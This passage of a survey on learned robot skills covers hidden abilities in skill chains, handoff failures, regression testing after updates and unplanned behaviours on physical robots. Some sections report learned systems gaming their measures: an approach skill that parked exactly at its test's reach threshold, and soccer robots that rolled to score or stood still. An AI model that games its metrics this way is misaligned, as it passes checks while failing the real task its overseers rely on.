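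Robots that write out their plans in words have a related problem. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that produces a text plan and then the movements to carry it out. The model could correctly plan to pick up the soup while the arm picked up the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the text was right every time and most failures came from the movements. The paper's remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate each, and carry out the one whose result best fits the plan. An observer of the volleyball system would also need to compare the plan with a predicted outcome.

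Training on results alone can improve a robot's actions without improving its explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. After training, the model often predicted better trajectories even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chooses its action. One test of faithfulness is to overwrite a stated decision, such as changing "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the car turns.

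The volleyball system would pass the first half of such a test, since replacing Set with Hover puts another network in control. Written reasoning may not control what a model does, because the model can produce it and then act on something else. But an observer of the volleyball system still has to know what each network currently does, and a name chosen before retraining is poor evidence of that.

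Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change directly in robots that discover skills without any reward. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* calls it semantic drift. The skills have numerical codes instead of names, and the same code produced different paths at different points in training. This left old recordings with outdated labels, which disrupted further learning. The researchers therefore relabelled each recording according to where the robot had actually gone, as judged by the current network. They also found that changing only the robot's starting position could change what a skill did, so a skill's label may not hold everywhere even if the network is frozen.

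Relabelling by outcome would be simple in volleyball, where a ball can go to only a few places. Zhang and colleagues have released training code for 11 low-level skills (counting the five versions of Hover separately), the high-level policy and co-self-play. Anyone who retrained the networks could feed the same passes to the old and new versions of Set and count how many balls each sends to the attacker and how many over the net.

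## Picking and placing skills that turned out to navigate

In *VER*, Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2022) trained a simulated household robot in two separate skills, picking up objects and putting them down, always starting within reach of the target. When they removed the skill that drives the robot around the apartment, the picking skill drove the robot to the object and picked it up in half of the runs.

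### Giving the skills control of the wheels

The robot's tasks come from the Home Assistant Benchmark, which Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Habitat 2.0*. A Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm, rearranges objects in simulated apartments. In the Tidy House scenario, it moves five objects. In Prepare Groceries, it moves three objects into or out of an open fridge. In Set Table, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and a piece of fruit from a closed fridge.

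The high-level policy is a task planner that already has the correct order of steps. For each object in Tidy House, it calls Navigate, Pick, Navigate and Place, and gives each skill the coordinates of the object or its destination. The coordinates don't specify where the robot must stand for its arm to reach them, so Navigate has to work out where to stop. If the robot stops slightly too far away, a Pick skill that moves only the arm will fail.

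Szot and colleagues' Pick skill controlled only the arm. They left base movement out of skills that didn't seem to need it, because training was faster without it. Each practice run for Pick started with the robot facing the object, its base shifted at random by about 10 centimetres. Wijmans and colleagues restored base movement so that a skill could correct small errors left by Navigate, and they also trained arm-only versions for comparison. They trained each skill for 500 million time steps, or about 190 days of robot time at 30 steps a second. Pick and Place still started within reach of their targets.

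### Removing the Navigate skill

On its own training task, Pick succeeded about 90 percent of the time whether or not it could move the base. In Tidy House, the two versions performed very differently:

| Navigate in the chain? | Can Pick and Place move the base? | Success in Tidy House |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2% finish all five objects |
| Yes | Yes | 90% place the first object, 32% finish all five |
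| No | Yes | 50% pick up the first object, 20% also place it |

The rise from 2 to 32 percent reflects a proportionally smaller improvement on each object, compounded over five objects. If all five were equally hard, a success rate of about 46 percent per object would give 2 percent overall, and about 80 percent would give 32 percent. Wijmans and colleagues attribute the gain to skills correcting Navigate's errors, which are more common just after the robot has put something down.

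They had planned for that kind of correction, but not for Pick and Place to sometimes work without the Navigate skill. With Navigate removed, the planner called Pick wherever the robot was, sometimes across the room from the object. After a successful pick, Place had to carry the object to its destination, which worked about two times in five. The overall success rate of 20 percent was about the same as that of a conventional system Szot and colleagues had tested, which had a Navigate skill and planned its arm movements around mapped obstacles.

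The ability was much weaker in the harder scenarios. Without Navigate, the first step succeeded in 15 percent of runs in Prepare Groceries, where the robot can accidentally close the fridge door, and in 4 percent in Set Table, where it has to open a drawer before it can pick anything up. Even with Navigate, base movement raised success in Prepare Groceries only from 0 to 5 percent, and success in Set Table stayed at 0.

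The 50 percent figure may overstate how well Pick navigates. The benchmark starts the robot at random positions, so some runs probably began close to the object. Running the arm-only chain without Navigate would show how many. Szot and colleagues also set no collision limit when they evaluated whole scenarios. If Wijmans and colleagues did the same, a robot could bump into furniture on the way and still succeed. On the other hand, some failures were not caused by navigation. In one of the project's videos, the robot picks up the wrong object.

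### Why Pick learned to drive

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that Pick and Place learned to navigate early in training. At that stage a policy has not yet learned that it hardly needs to move the base, so it sometimes drives the robot away from the object and has to come back. Later it learns to stay close but, in their view, keeps the ability to return.

To check this, they watched a Pick policy from early in training. It tended to drift away from the object and sometimes came back. But these movements were small and infrequent, so crossing a room goes far beyond what the skill had practised. The check shows that Pick had some experience of returning, but not that this experience caused the later ability. It is also a little surprising that the ability lasted, since forgetting may have damaged the volleyball skills trained without a KL penalty.

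The reward could explain why the robot comes back. In Szot and colleagues' version, Pick gained 20 points for every metre the gripper moved closer to the object and lost 20 for every metre it moved away, whether the movement came from the arm or the wheels. Driving half a metre away would lose 10 points, and driving back would immediately recover them. The skill also received the object's relative position at every step, so a rule such as "drive towards the object until the arm can reach it" could work at 5 metres as well as at half a metre. This explanation assumes that Wijmans and colleagues, who reused these skills, also kept the reward.

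Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study when a policy trained on nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their proof concerns policies that choose the same action a in state s whether the target is the final goal g or a waypoint w on the shortest route to it:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Suppose such a policy always takes the best route to goals within a distance c. For a goal up to 2c away, it can act as if it were heading for the halfway point, which is within its range, and then continue from there. The same argument extends its range to 4c, then 8c, and so on.

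The proof requires the policy to handle nearby goals from every possible starting state. Pick's training didn't meet this condition, because the robot always started beside the target and never practised short drives through a doorway or across the middle of a room. The theory therefore helps explain Pick's ability to navigate but doesn't guarantee it.

In practice, success falls with distance. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of success that remains each time the distance doubles. As an invented example, suppose the objects in Tidy House were eight times as far away as in Pick's training, which is three doublings. If success fell from 90 to 50 percent, η would be about 0.82. The best method in one of their simple navigation tests had an η of about 0.8. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away. Several methods reached some goals beyond that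 distance, but none generalised perfectly.

Other networks don't extend their range. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) trained a single network to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. After 500,000 training steps, it succeeded in only 2 percent of tests on new layouts, and only when the goal was in the room where it started. It received a reward only for reaching the goal, with a small penalty for each step, whereas Szot and colleagues' Pick was rewarded for every bit of progress.

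Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would end each of Pick's practice runs as soon as the base moved more than, say, 20 centimetres from its starting point. If the skill could no longer cross a room after this training, the early wandering probably mattered. The second would save copies of Pick throughout training and start each one far from the object. If the ability to cross a room appeared early and persisted, that would fit Wijmans and colleagues' account. If it improved steadily as Pick got better at its own task, that would suggest a general rule for approaching objects.

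### Other household robots

Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022) used the same benchmark in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* and deliberately let their skills move the robot's base, so that the robot could get closer before reaching for an object. They started Pick and Place up to 2 metres from the target. With object positions that were new to the robot, base movement raised average success across the three scenarios from 57.4 to 64.9 percent. A better reward for Navigate raised it further, to 71.2 percent.

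However, when Gu and colleagues increased the starting distance to 4 metres, success fell to 55.2 percent, and they concluded that their skills could not yet handle long-range navigation. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but they trained their skills for 100 million steps instead of 500 million, and their figure is for completing entire scenarios, while the 50 percent for Pick is for a single object. They also kept Navigate in the chain, so their test doesn't show how far Pick could have driven by itself. The two results are compatible if skills can cover long distances but do so unreliably, especially after less training.

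More recent projects often add a separate component to position the base. *Mobi-π* (2025) reports that driving to an object without considering the manipulation policy often leaves the robot where the policy fails. *ComManip* (2026) trains a policy for one small region and moves the base to suit it. Both train their manipulation policies on recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error. If Wijmans and colleagues are right about early wandering, such policies should not learn to drive back to an object unless the demonstrations include recoveries. Neither project therefore counts as a failed replication.

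People also find it hard to tell where a learned skill will work. *N2M* (2025) describes 20 trials in which a robot had to pick up an empty chip box and drop it in a bin. Putting the robot within reach of its target did not ensure success, and human operators struggled to choose a good position until they had watched the policy for several trials. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested four policies from the same positions around a refrigerator and found that they succeeded from different ones, so a skill's working range depends on the trained network as well as the length of the robot's arm.

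### Extra actions and hidden abilities

Wijmans and colleagues deliberately allowed base movement, expecting it to correct small errors, but they didn't foresee how much the skills would use it. In the language of options, Pick's designers gave it an initiation set of positions within reach of the object, but it sometimes succeeded from a much larger part of the apartment. A test that starts only within reach cannot detect the difference, so both versions of Pick scored about 90 percent.

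When the skill for opening a cabinet could also move the robot's base, the robot tended to drive away from the cabinet after opening it. Wijmans and colleagues dealt with this by adding another call to Navigate before Pick in the Set Table task. Gu and colleagues had restricted such movement during training by deducting a few points from their drawer-opening skill for driving, and by counting an attempt as a failure if the robot left a 2-by-3-metre area in front of the drawer.

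A Pick skill's ability to navigate is useful, but it can cause trouble when the planner makes a mistake. If the planner calls Pick too early and the skill controls only the arm, the robot stays where it is and fails to grasp anything. If the skill also controls the wheels, the robot may drive across the room, even though nobody tested the skill for driving.

Designers can avoid this by removing the actions a skill doesn't need. Nouri and colleagues filtered the outputs of their robot-arm skills so that Reach could not rotate or close the gripper and Lift could not open it. The whole chain succeeded in 85.8 percent of runs, and each skill's success rate in the chain was within 3 percentage points of its rate when tested alone. The filters may have helped make the chain predictable, but each skill had also practised from states left by the one before it, and they didn't compare it with an unfiltered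 chain. The robot also can't use a removed action to recover from a mistake, which was a major drawback in Tidy House.

Later versions of the household benchmark are not well suited to finding this kind of ability. In *Habitat 3.0* (2023), Pick moves the base by design. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilt the benchmark with more realistic grasping, but replaced Navigate with a teleport that puts the robot at the kind of starting position used in training. *MobileWAM* (2026) reports a 73 percent success rate on that version of Set Table, but this is an average over seven separate subtasks, so a skill's ability to cross a room would not raise it.

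Success rates can also hide differences in how a skill works. Shukla and colleagues automatically labelled events such as contact, grasping and dropping in each run. In Prepare Groceries, their Place skills let go of the object near its goal about as often as they dropped it from farther away, and both counted as success. This method detects only behaviours that someone has defined in advance, so it would reveal a Pick skill that navigates only if there were a label for driving.

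A more direct test would start each skill from a grid of positions across the whole apartment, including places where the planner should never call it. The test would record the robot's path and any collisions, as well as whether the skill succeeds. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the skill's range had changed.

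## What happens at handoffs and when one skill is replaced

Unplanned behaviour in a chain of skills is often simply failure. The robot stalls, closes its gripper on nothing or opens the wrong drawer, even though each skill passed its own tests. Researchers have counted these failures, and the counts show how well an engineer can predict the performance of the whole chain from a test of one skill.

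### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task needs five skills in a row, each of which succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the skills fail independently, the whole task succeeds 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Raising that to 90 percent would require each skill to succeed about 98 percent of the time.

The multiplication itself doesn't require independence. The success rate S of a chain of m skills is always

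S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

provided that each p is a conditional rate, meaning how often that skill succeeds once all the earlier ones have. Independence becomes an assumption when an engineer fills in rates measured on each skill alone, from starting states that its designers chose.

This shortcut works fairly well for Nouri and colleagues' robot arm, whose skills were trained from their predecessors' end states. In the chain, Reach succeeded 95.6 percent of the time, Grasp 91.2 and Lift 98.5, which multiply to 86 percent. The rates measured alone predict 91 percent. Handoffs cannot explain the whole gap, because Reach, which has no predecessor, also did slightly worse in the chain. Adding a fourth skill, which places the cube on another cube, lowered success to 71.6 percent.

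### What the previous skill leaves behind

A network produces a command for any input, but training tunes those commands only for the kinds of state it includes. If a robot stops a little too far to the left, its reaching skill gets an unfamiliar view of the target and may move the arm slightly wrong. That puts the arm in a state even less like those in training, and the errors can grow from there. The robot may then stall or do the wrong thing. In one run by Gu and colleagues, the robot stopped between two drawers and then opened the wrong one.

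Chained skills can fail far more often than their separate success rates predict. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of three simulated kitchen skills, such as opening a drawer and then putting a bowl on a plate. The skills succeeded 79 percent of the time on average when tested alone. In the chains, 88.5 percent of runs got through the first skill, 34.3 percent through the second and 7.6 percent through all three. If failures had been independent, about half of the runs would have finished.

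These were the ten worst chains, selected because they succeeded at most 30 percent of the time. All 20 chains still averaged only 28.6 percent. The skills were also learned from demonstrations, which may contain few recoveries.

To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues used the simulator to put parts of the scene back where they had been in training:

| What the team reset when a skill stalled | Runs that finished all three skills |
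|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and displaced objects the next skill didn't need | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The arm's position hardly mattered, and the object the next skill had to handle was usually within about a centimetre of its normal place. Most of the drop in success came from changes in the rest of the scene, such as a drawer that an earlier skill had correctly opened. A full reset restored success to about the rate that independent skills would achieve. The resets don't show whether an open drawer mainly caused errors in the network's output or mainly got in the arm's way, because closing it removes both problems.

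Repeated attempts show that the independence assumption fails badly here. At least one of eight attempts succeeded from a normal starting state, but all eight failed from the states in the middle of a chain. The skill was failing for the same reason each time, rather than through bad luck that another attempt might avoid.

A skill can also meet its own end condition but leave the robot in a state where the next skill fails. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, give the example of a robot that drives towards a can and stops once the can is visible, but is still too far away to grasp it. Their skills, also trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 67 to 100 percent of tests from clean starting states. In ten household tasks, the same skills completed an average of only 19.5 percent of the planned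 steps.

Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed skill attempts from one round of tests by cause, using causes assigned by an AI model that looks at the camera images, so the counts are approximate. In 58, the robot got to the right place but fumbled the grasp, the switch or the placement. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot went for the wrong object, and in 35, navigation stopped out of arm's reach. Two people who reviewed a sample agreed with 20 of the model's 21 failure verdicts, but the published review doesn't cover its passes, which may be less reliable. In one attempt at bringing in firewood, the model judged 15 of 16 skill attempts successful, but the task still failed.

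Making a skill's end condition stricter can expose the problem. When Rui and colleagues required navigation to end within arm's reach, the robot made 25 more attempts to drive to its targets and completed only one task, turning on a radio. Fumbled actions remained the most common cause of failure.

Handoff errors can occur whether or not the navigation skill is learned. *ASC* (2023) reports that a physical robot using a fixed sequence of skills moved 23 of 30 objects in an apartment and 21 of 30 in a laboratory, and that most failures came from stopping in a poor position. When a conventional map-based method replaced the learned navigation, it moved 22 and 21. Leftover movement from one skill can also disturb the next, as sometimes happened in *UniCross* (2026) when a simulated hand was still moving after a grasp.

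### Swapping one skill for another version

Engineers also retrain skills that are already in use, and then need to know whether the chains containing them still work. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, tested this by swapping skills between chains. They divided each task into four phases, Reach, Grasp, Lift and Place, and used reinforcement learning to train four versions of each skill that differed only in their random seed. They then replaced skills in one chain with those from another version and ran the old and new chains from the same 100 starting states, so that neither could look better because it got easier starts.

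The main task was for two simulated arms to fit a peg into a hole. Qin and colleagues first tested each skill alone by letting it control the robot for the entire attempt. One version of Reach completed the task 88 percent of the time, while none of the other 15 skills exceeded 32 percent. The table shows how often the whole chain succeeded with each version of Reach, calling the four versions A to D:

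| Source of the other three skills | Reach A | Reach B | Reach C | Reach D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 16% | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| Version B | 29% | 19% | 48% | 74% |
| Version C | 8% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| Version D | 17% | 12% | 40% | 71% |
| *None (Reach alone)* | 5% | 3% | 27% | 88% |

Giving chain B the Reach skill from version D raised its success rate by 55 percentage points, from 19 to 74 percent. Giving chain D the Reach skill from version B lowered its success rate by 59 points. The average change across all 12 possible swaps was close to zero, so reporting only the average would hide these effects.

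Qin and colleagues also swapped several skills at once. When they replaced skills from version A with those from version D, the combinations that used D's Reach succeeded 70.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 18.1 percent for those that kept A's Reach. Swapping Grasp, Lift or Place changed the success rate much less.

Because there were only four versions, and they could differ in ways other than quality, the team made new Reach networks by blending the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) of version D with those of each of the others, in steps of 10 percent. Many of the blends in the middle failed completely, and so did the chains that used them. Across 33 blends, the correlation between success alone and success in the chain was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Since no training run had produced these blends, this is good evidence that the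 quality of the Reach network drives the result.

However, the "Reach" skill did the whole job in the test where it scored 88 percent, so that figure does not measure how well it reaches. Its name is misleading, as "Pick" was for the household skill that could cross a room. No single-swap chain that included it scored above 83 percent, so the other three skills may have added nothing. The correlation is probably high partly because the same network performs most of the task in both tests.

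### Why the decisive skill was hard to spot

Measuring how differently the versions of a skill behave would be a quicker way to look for an important one, but it did not single out the decisive Reach skill. Qin and colleagues measured the average distance between the versions' commands, and the decisive skill ranked third of four. The most unusual version succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Across all 16 skills, unusual behaviour was somewhat associated with higher success, but the decisive skill ranked only seventh.

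The measure misses the decisive skill because distance doesn't show whether a difference helps. A network can be unusual because it works well or because it makes the robot flail. The decisive skill was not extreme in other respects either. It ranked second of four for smoothness and path length, and the states it left the robot in varied less than average. A classifier could tell all four versions apart, but the decisive one was the least distinctive.

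How much a skill helped a chain also depended on its place in the sequence. In a second task, opening a door, one version of Grasp succeeded 73 percent of the time alone, and the other versions at most 3 percent. Putting it into a failing chain raised that chain's success from 0 to 83 percent. A version of Place that succeeded 80 percent of the time alone made no difference to the same chain, because the earlier skills had ruined the attempt before Place took over. This result comes from one chain and 30 starting states, since the other chains either succeeded anyway or gave unclear results, but the jump is too large to be noise.

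### Retesting after an update

Retesting every chain after every update takes a lot of time. On the peg task, Qin and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether to accept each of 48 possible replacements. They counted a replacement as good only if the new chain succeeded more often than the old one over the 100 starts.

| Method | Correct decisions | Harmful updates accepted (of 24) | Share of updates that needed a chain test |
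|---|---|---|---|
| Test the skill alone | 75% | 11 | 0% |
| Test the skill alone, and the chain only in close cases | 81.25% | 9 | 50% |
| Test the chain every time | 75% | 12 | 100% |

A case counted as close when the old and new skills differed by less than 10 points when tested alone. Running the same number of chain tests on randomly chosen cases gave 75.1 percent correct decisions on average, so the rule for choosing cases helped.

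Testing the chain every time did no better than not testing it at all, because the rule for accepting an update tolerated a drop of up to 5 points, while the answer key counted any drop, and even a tie, as harmful. All 12 mistakes fell within that margin. With no tolerance, full testing would have agreed with the answer key almost by definition, because both used the same runs. With only 30 starts per test, full testing scored 85.4 percent and the less demanding test scored 64.6 percent. When the team used separate starts for the decision and the answer key, the mixed method scored 68.8 and 77.1 percent in two trials, and the less demanding test did better in one of them.

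The simpler test is useful for sorting updates, but a designer who relied on it here would have accepted nearly half of the harmful ones. It still takes some work, since each newly trained skill must be tested separately. It also requires skills that differ in quality and sometimes complete the task alone. Only two of the seven tasks Qin and colleagues tried met this requirement. In one of the others, every version always succeeded, and in the remaining four, every version always failed.

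### Learning stuck at the first failing step

Retesting becomes harder when a system updates itself continually. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which AI coding agents watched a simulated kitchen robot fail, rewrote its skills and tested the changes. The main task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, took about 15 steps. The agents got 57 changes accepted, but the robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task. These skills were programs that call vision and planning models, not networks trained by reinforcement learning, but chaining them poses a similar problem.

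Wang gives a formula for how much an improvement Δpⱼ in step j adds to the success rate S of the whole task:

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the last is the chance of completing every later step. In an invented five-step task where each step succeeds half the time, raising step 4's success rate from 50 to 70 percent adds 0.125 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.25 percentage points, to the success rate of the whole task.

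Raising step 1 by the same amount also adds 1.25 points, because the two brackets together always equal S divided by pⱼ. An equal gain therefore adds most at the weakest step, wherever that step comes in the chain. Early steps do have the advantage of producing more evidence. In 100 attempts at the invented task, the robot tries step 1 every time, but step 4 only about 12 times and step 5 about 6. The later steps produce few failures to learn from and few chances to tell whether a change has helped.

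Failures in the fridge task were much more concentrated in the early steps. In the later rounds, 57 percent of attempts failed at the first step, 2.7 percent passed four steps and 0.9 percent passed five. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which comes first in every task. In one round, the robot didn't reach the grasp in five of the six new scenes used to test a grasping change. A later grasping change did better in repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot failed all of its next 60 task attempts.

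Even with too little evidence about later steps, learning would eventually move past the first step if that step could be fixed. Here the agents kept adding geometric rules for recognising "the top shelf", but the rules worked only from some viewpoints. An existing model that relates words to whole images picked out the shelf correctly in all four camera views Wang tried, but the robot never used the models of this kind that the agents tried to add. The case shows how learning can get stuck, but it was a single run without a control group, during which people repaired the testing software 113 times, so it can't show how often this happens.

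The formula also assumes that changing one step does not affect the success rates of the others, which is often false at handoffs. For much of the project, the test for the approach skill counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The skill learned to park the robot almost exactly at that limit, and Wang found 276 successes within a millimetre of it. The approach skill did better on its own test but made the grasp that followed harder, because the arm could not reach the object from where the robot had parked.

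This helps explain why success alone was a good guide in the peg task but a poor one in the kitchen. Qin and colleagues let each skill attempt the whole task, so a skill that caused trouble later scored badly. Wang's approach skill was tested only up to the handoff, so its score didn't reflect any trouble it caused afterwards.

An engineer can't tell from either kind of score which new behaviours an update will bring. A retrained volleyball Attack skill could score as many points as the old one whether or not it somersaults. In the kitchen project, the robot put an object in the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but nine of those successes came after an earlier step had failed. In most of the successes, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

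## What has been seen on physical robots

Most of the unplanned behaviours described so far, including the drones' somersault, appeared only in simulation, where crashes do no damage and gears never break. On physical robots, the best-documented unplanned behaviours are ways of moving, such as a faster turn or a quick recovery from a stumble. Engineers have also trained robots to stop some behaviours because those behaviours damaged the hardware. The evidence on handoffs between skills is more limited, since most of the counts come from simulation and the physical robots appear mainly in videos.

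### A humanoid that pivots on the corner of its foot

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a soccer controller in simulation and ran it without further training on the Robotis OP3, a humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints. Two robots played one-on-one on a pitch 5 metres by 4 metres, and cameras around it tracked the players and the ball.

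The team first trained two skills separately. One got the robot up from the ground, using key poses from an existing scripted routine. The other scored goals against an opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. A third network then learned to play whole matches. A KL penalty, like the one in the volleyball project, kept this network close to the scoring skill while the robot was upright and close to the get-up skill otherwise. Unlike in the volleyball project, the penalty faded to zero once the network's expected return passed a set level. After that, the network learned only from the game's rewards, playing against earlier copies of itself. The finished robot runs only this third network, so it has no handoffs between skills.

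The robot learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, a movement that nobody had scripted. The team compared its movements with the robot's standard scripted controllers:

| Measure | Scripted controller | Learned, physical robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (rad/s) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
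| Ball speed, standing kick (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

The pivot clearly carried over to the physical robot, which turned 11 percent more slowly than in simulation but four times as fast as the scripted controller. With a run-up, it also kicked the ball at 2.77 metres per second, a third faster than the scripted kick. The scripted controllers are easy to beat because they replay set movements without reacting to the robot's balance. A stronger comparison is with a walking controller of the kind leading robot soccer teams use, which other researchers optimised. On a simulated OP3, it walked at 0.45 metres per second and turned at 2.01 radians per second, both slower than the learned controller on the physical robot.

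The robots also learned to defend by placing themselves between an attacker and their own goal, which some robot soccer teams program by hand. Haarnoja and colleagues tested this in simulation with a stationary opponent who had the ball. In all 10 trials, the trained player walked onto the line between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. In 10 control trials with the opponent away from the ball, it went straight to the ball.

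In a companion test on the physical robot, the opponent blocked the robot's path to the ball. The robot walked around the opponent in all 10 trials and scored in 9. In 14 control trials with the path clear, it walked directly to the ball and scored in 13. The controls make this good evidence that the network responds to its opponent, but the samples are small, and ten successes in ten trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

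Defending is less surprising than the pivot, because conceding a goal lowered the reward. The player's shorter steps are harder to explain. When it approached an opponent who had the ball, it took about 30 short steps, compared with 20 longer ones when the ball was free. Human defenders shorten their steps so that they can react quickly, but Haarnoja and colleagues say the reason is unclear in their robot, which may simply be trying to stay in front of its goal.

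In another test, the robot had to get up from the ground and score within 10 seconds. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation (70 percent) and 29 of 50 on hardware (58 percent), a gap that could be due to chance in samples this small. The physical robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so none of its 21 misses came from failing to switch from getting up to kicking.

### Behaviours that broke the robot

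The designers changed the rewards to remove some behaviours their earlier controllers had learned. Hard running and kicking sent shocks through the knees that broke their gears, so the designers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton-metres. The controllers also tended to lean forward as they walked, which made them faster, but the physical robot often fell on its front. The designers therefore rewarded the robot for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. With both changes, the robots rarely broke a knee gear and still played well.

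Like the somersault, these behaviours were not designed, but they increased the reward in simulation. They became harmful only on a physical robot, whose knees were weaker and balance less certain than in simulation. The designers could have included a penalty for broken gears from the start, but they needed physical trials to learn that it mattered.

During training, the team varied the simulated friction, added weights and delays, and pushed the robot at random. Controllers trained without these disturbances fell every step or two on the physical robots and could not score.

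Training without the two separate skills produced odder results, all in simulation. When the reward depended only on goals scored and conceded, the robot never learned to get up. It rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the full set of rewards, including a penalty for being on the ground, it got up and then stood still, though walking towards the ball would have earned extra reward. Splitting the task prevented both behaviours.

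The get-up skill also seems to have limited what the robot learned later. The finished robot walks in many ways but gets up much the same way each time, possibly because the KL penalty steered it towards the scripted routine. Haarnoja and colleagues used as few separate skills as they could, to leave room for behaviour they had not planned.

### Blending networks on a four-legged robot

Three years earlier, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, had blended skills on Jueying, a four-legged robot weighing 40 kilograms. The blend described earlier for the kicking humanoid mixes the commands of several networks. Yang and colleagues mix the networks themselves. At every time step, a gating network sets eight weights α, and the robot runs a new network whose internal numbers θ are the weighted average of those in eight expert networks:

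θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₈θ₈

Averaging networks together can easily go wrong, as it did for many of the Reach skills that Qin and colleagues blended. Yang and colleagues probably avoided this problem by training the experts and the gating network together, so that training directly improved the blend.

The eight experts started as copies of two skills, trotting and recovering from a fall, and were then trained together to follow a target. They ended up with different specialities, including left turns, right turns, balancing and rolling over. The designers had counted seven situations that needed an expert and added an eighth network as a spare. With this extra network, small-step and large-step trotting each got a separate expert during training.

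The robot's steering was largely planned. The reward covered the robot's heading towards its target, and the designers had listed left and right steering among the situations it would face. Yang and colleagues call steering an emerged skill because neither of the original skills included it.

The transitions between movements are a better example of undesigned behaviour. In one laboratory run, the physical robot tripped three times in succession. Each time, it restored its posture in about 0.5 seconds and returned to a trot in another 0.4 seconds, without human help. Nobody had scripted the transition from stumbling to trotting. In another run, on a grass slope, the robot was knocked over, got up and went on trotting.

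These are individual runs, and the team ran its more extreme tests, such as a moving slope and failed motors, only in simulation. Simulated motors can respond instantly, so a learning algorithm may come to rely on jerky movements that real motors cannot follow. To prevent this, the designers smoothed the commands with a filter that weakened changes faster than 5 cycles per second. They lowered the limit to 3 cycles per second on the physical robot for safety. Such a filter can suppress harmless surprises as well as dangerous ones, so the physical robot may have shown less unexpected behaviour than the networks would produce without the filter.

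In the newer blend by Gigliotti and colleagues, the mixing network came to favour the kick only near the ball, largely because the group penalised both the size of the kick's commands and the kick's share of the mixture during training. Kicking far from the ball therefore lowered the reward and brought no benefit. The group reports no quantitative results and does not make clear whether the kicking robot was physical or simulated, so this case is weak evidence about hardware.

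### Switching moves in fights and on obstacle courses

Fighting is a demanding test of switching between skills, because an operator may call for a new move before the last one is finished. In *RPG*, Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to jump, punch, swing a sword and kick, with each skill imitating a recorded human movement. Training could randomly cut a move short at any time step, and another skill had to take over from whatever state the robot was in. Afterwards, a gating network learned to blend the four frozen skills.

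The team compared this system with skills that had each trained alone, making 20 attempts at every possible switch. A switch counted as a success if the robot completed it without falling. Averaged over the four moves that could come next, the results were:

| First move | Skills trained alone | Skills trained with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 15% | 78% |
| Punch | 48% | 81% |
| Sword swing | 48% | 86% |
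| Kick | 46% | 80% |

For the skills trained alone, the hardest switch was from a jump to a kick, which succeeded once in 20 attempts. With the new method, it succeeded 15 times. Tests of single moves would not have shown this difference, because both sets of skills reproduced their own movements about equally well. The counts probably come from simulation, where Xin and colleagues ran most of their experiments. Their evidence from the physical G1 consists of image sequences, including ones of three jumps in a row and of a return to standing after an interrupted move.

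Random interruptions widen the range of states from which a skill can start. Gigliotti and colleagues instead try to leave the skills unchanged and train a short behaviour to connect them. Their jumping skill was trained from a standstill and fails outright if it starts while the robot is walking. The connecting behaviour guides the robot into a moving crouch, and the jump succeeds from there even though it was never trained from such a state. The household Pick skill also worked from states outside its training, and in both cases the evidence is a video.

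*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that is 90 centimetres tall and has a depth camera on its chest. It has one skill for walking over difficult ground and others for climbing onto boxes and vaulting over them. If the handoff from walking to the other skills is not trained, the robot tries to walk through the box. Merging all the skills into one network did not solve the problem. The robot often kept walking until it hit the obstacle, or stepped repeatedly on the spot.

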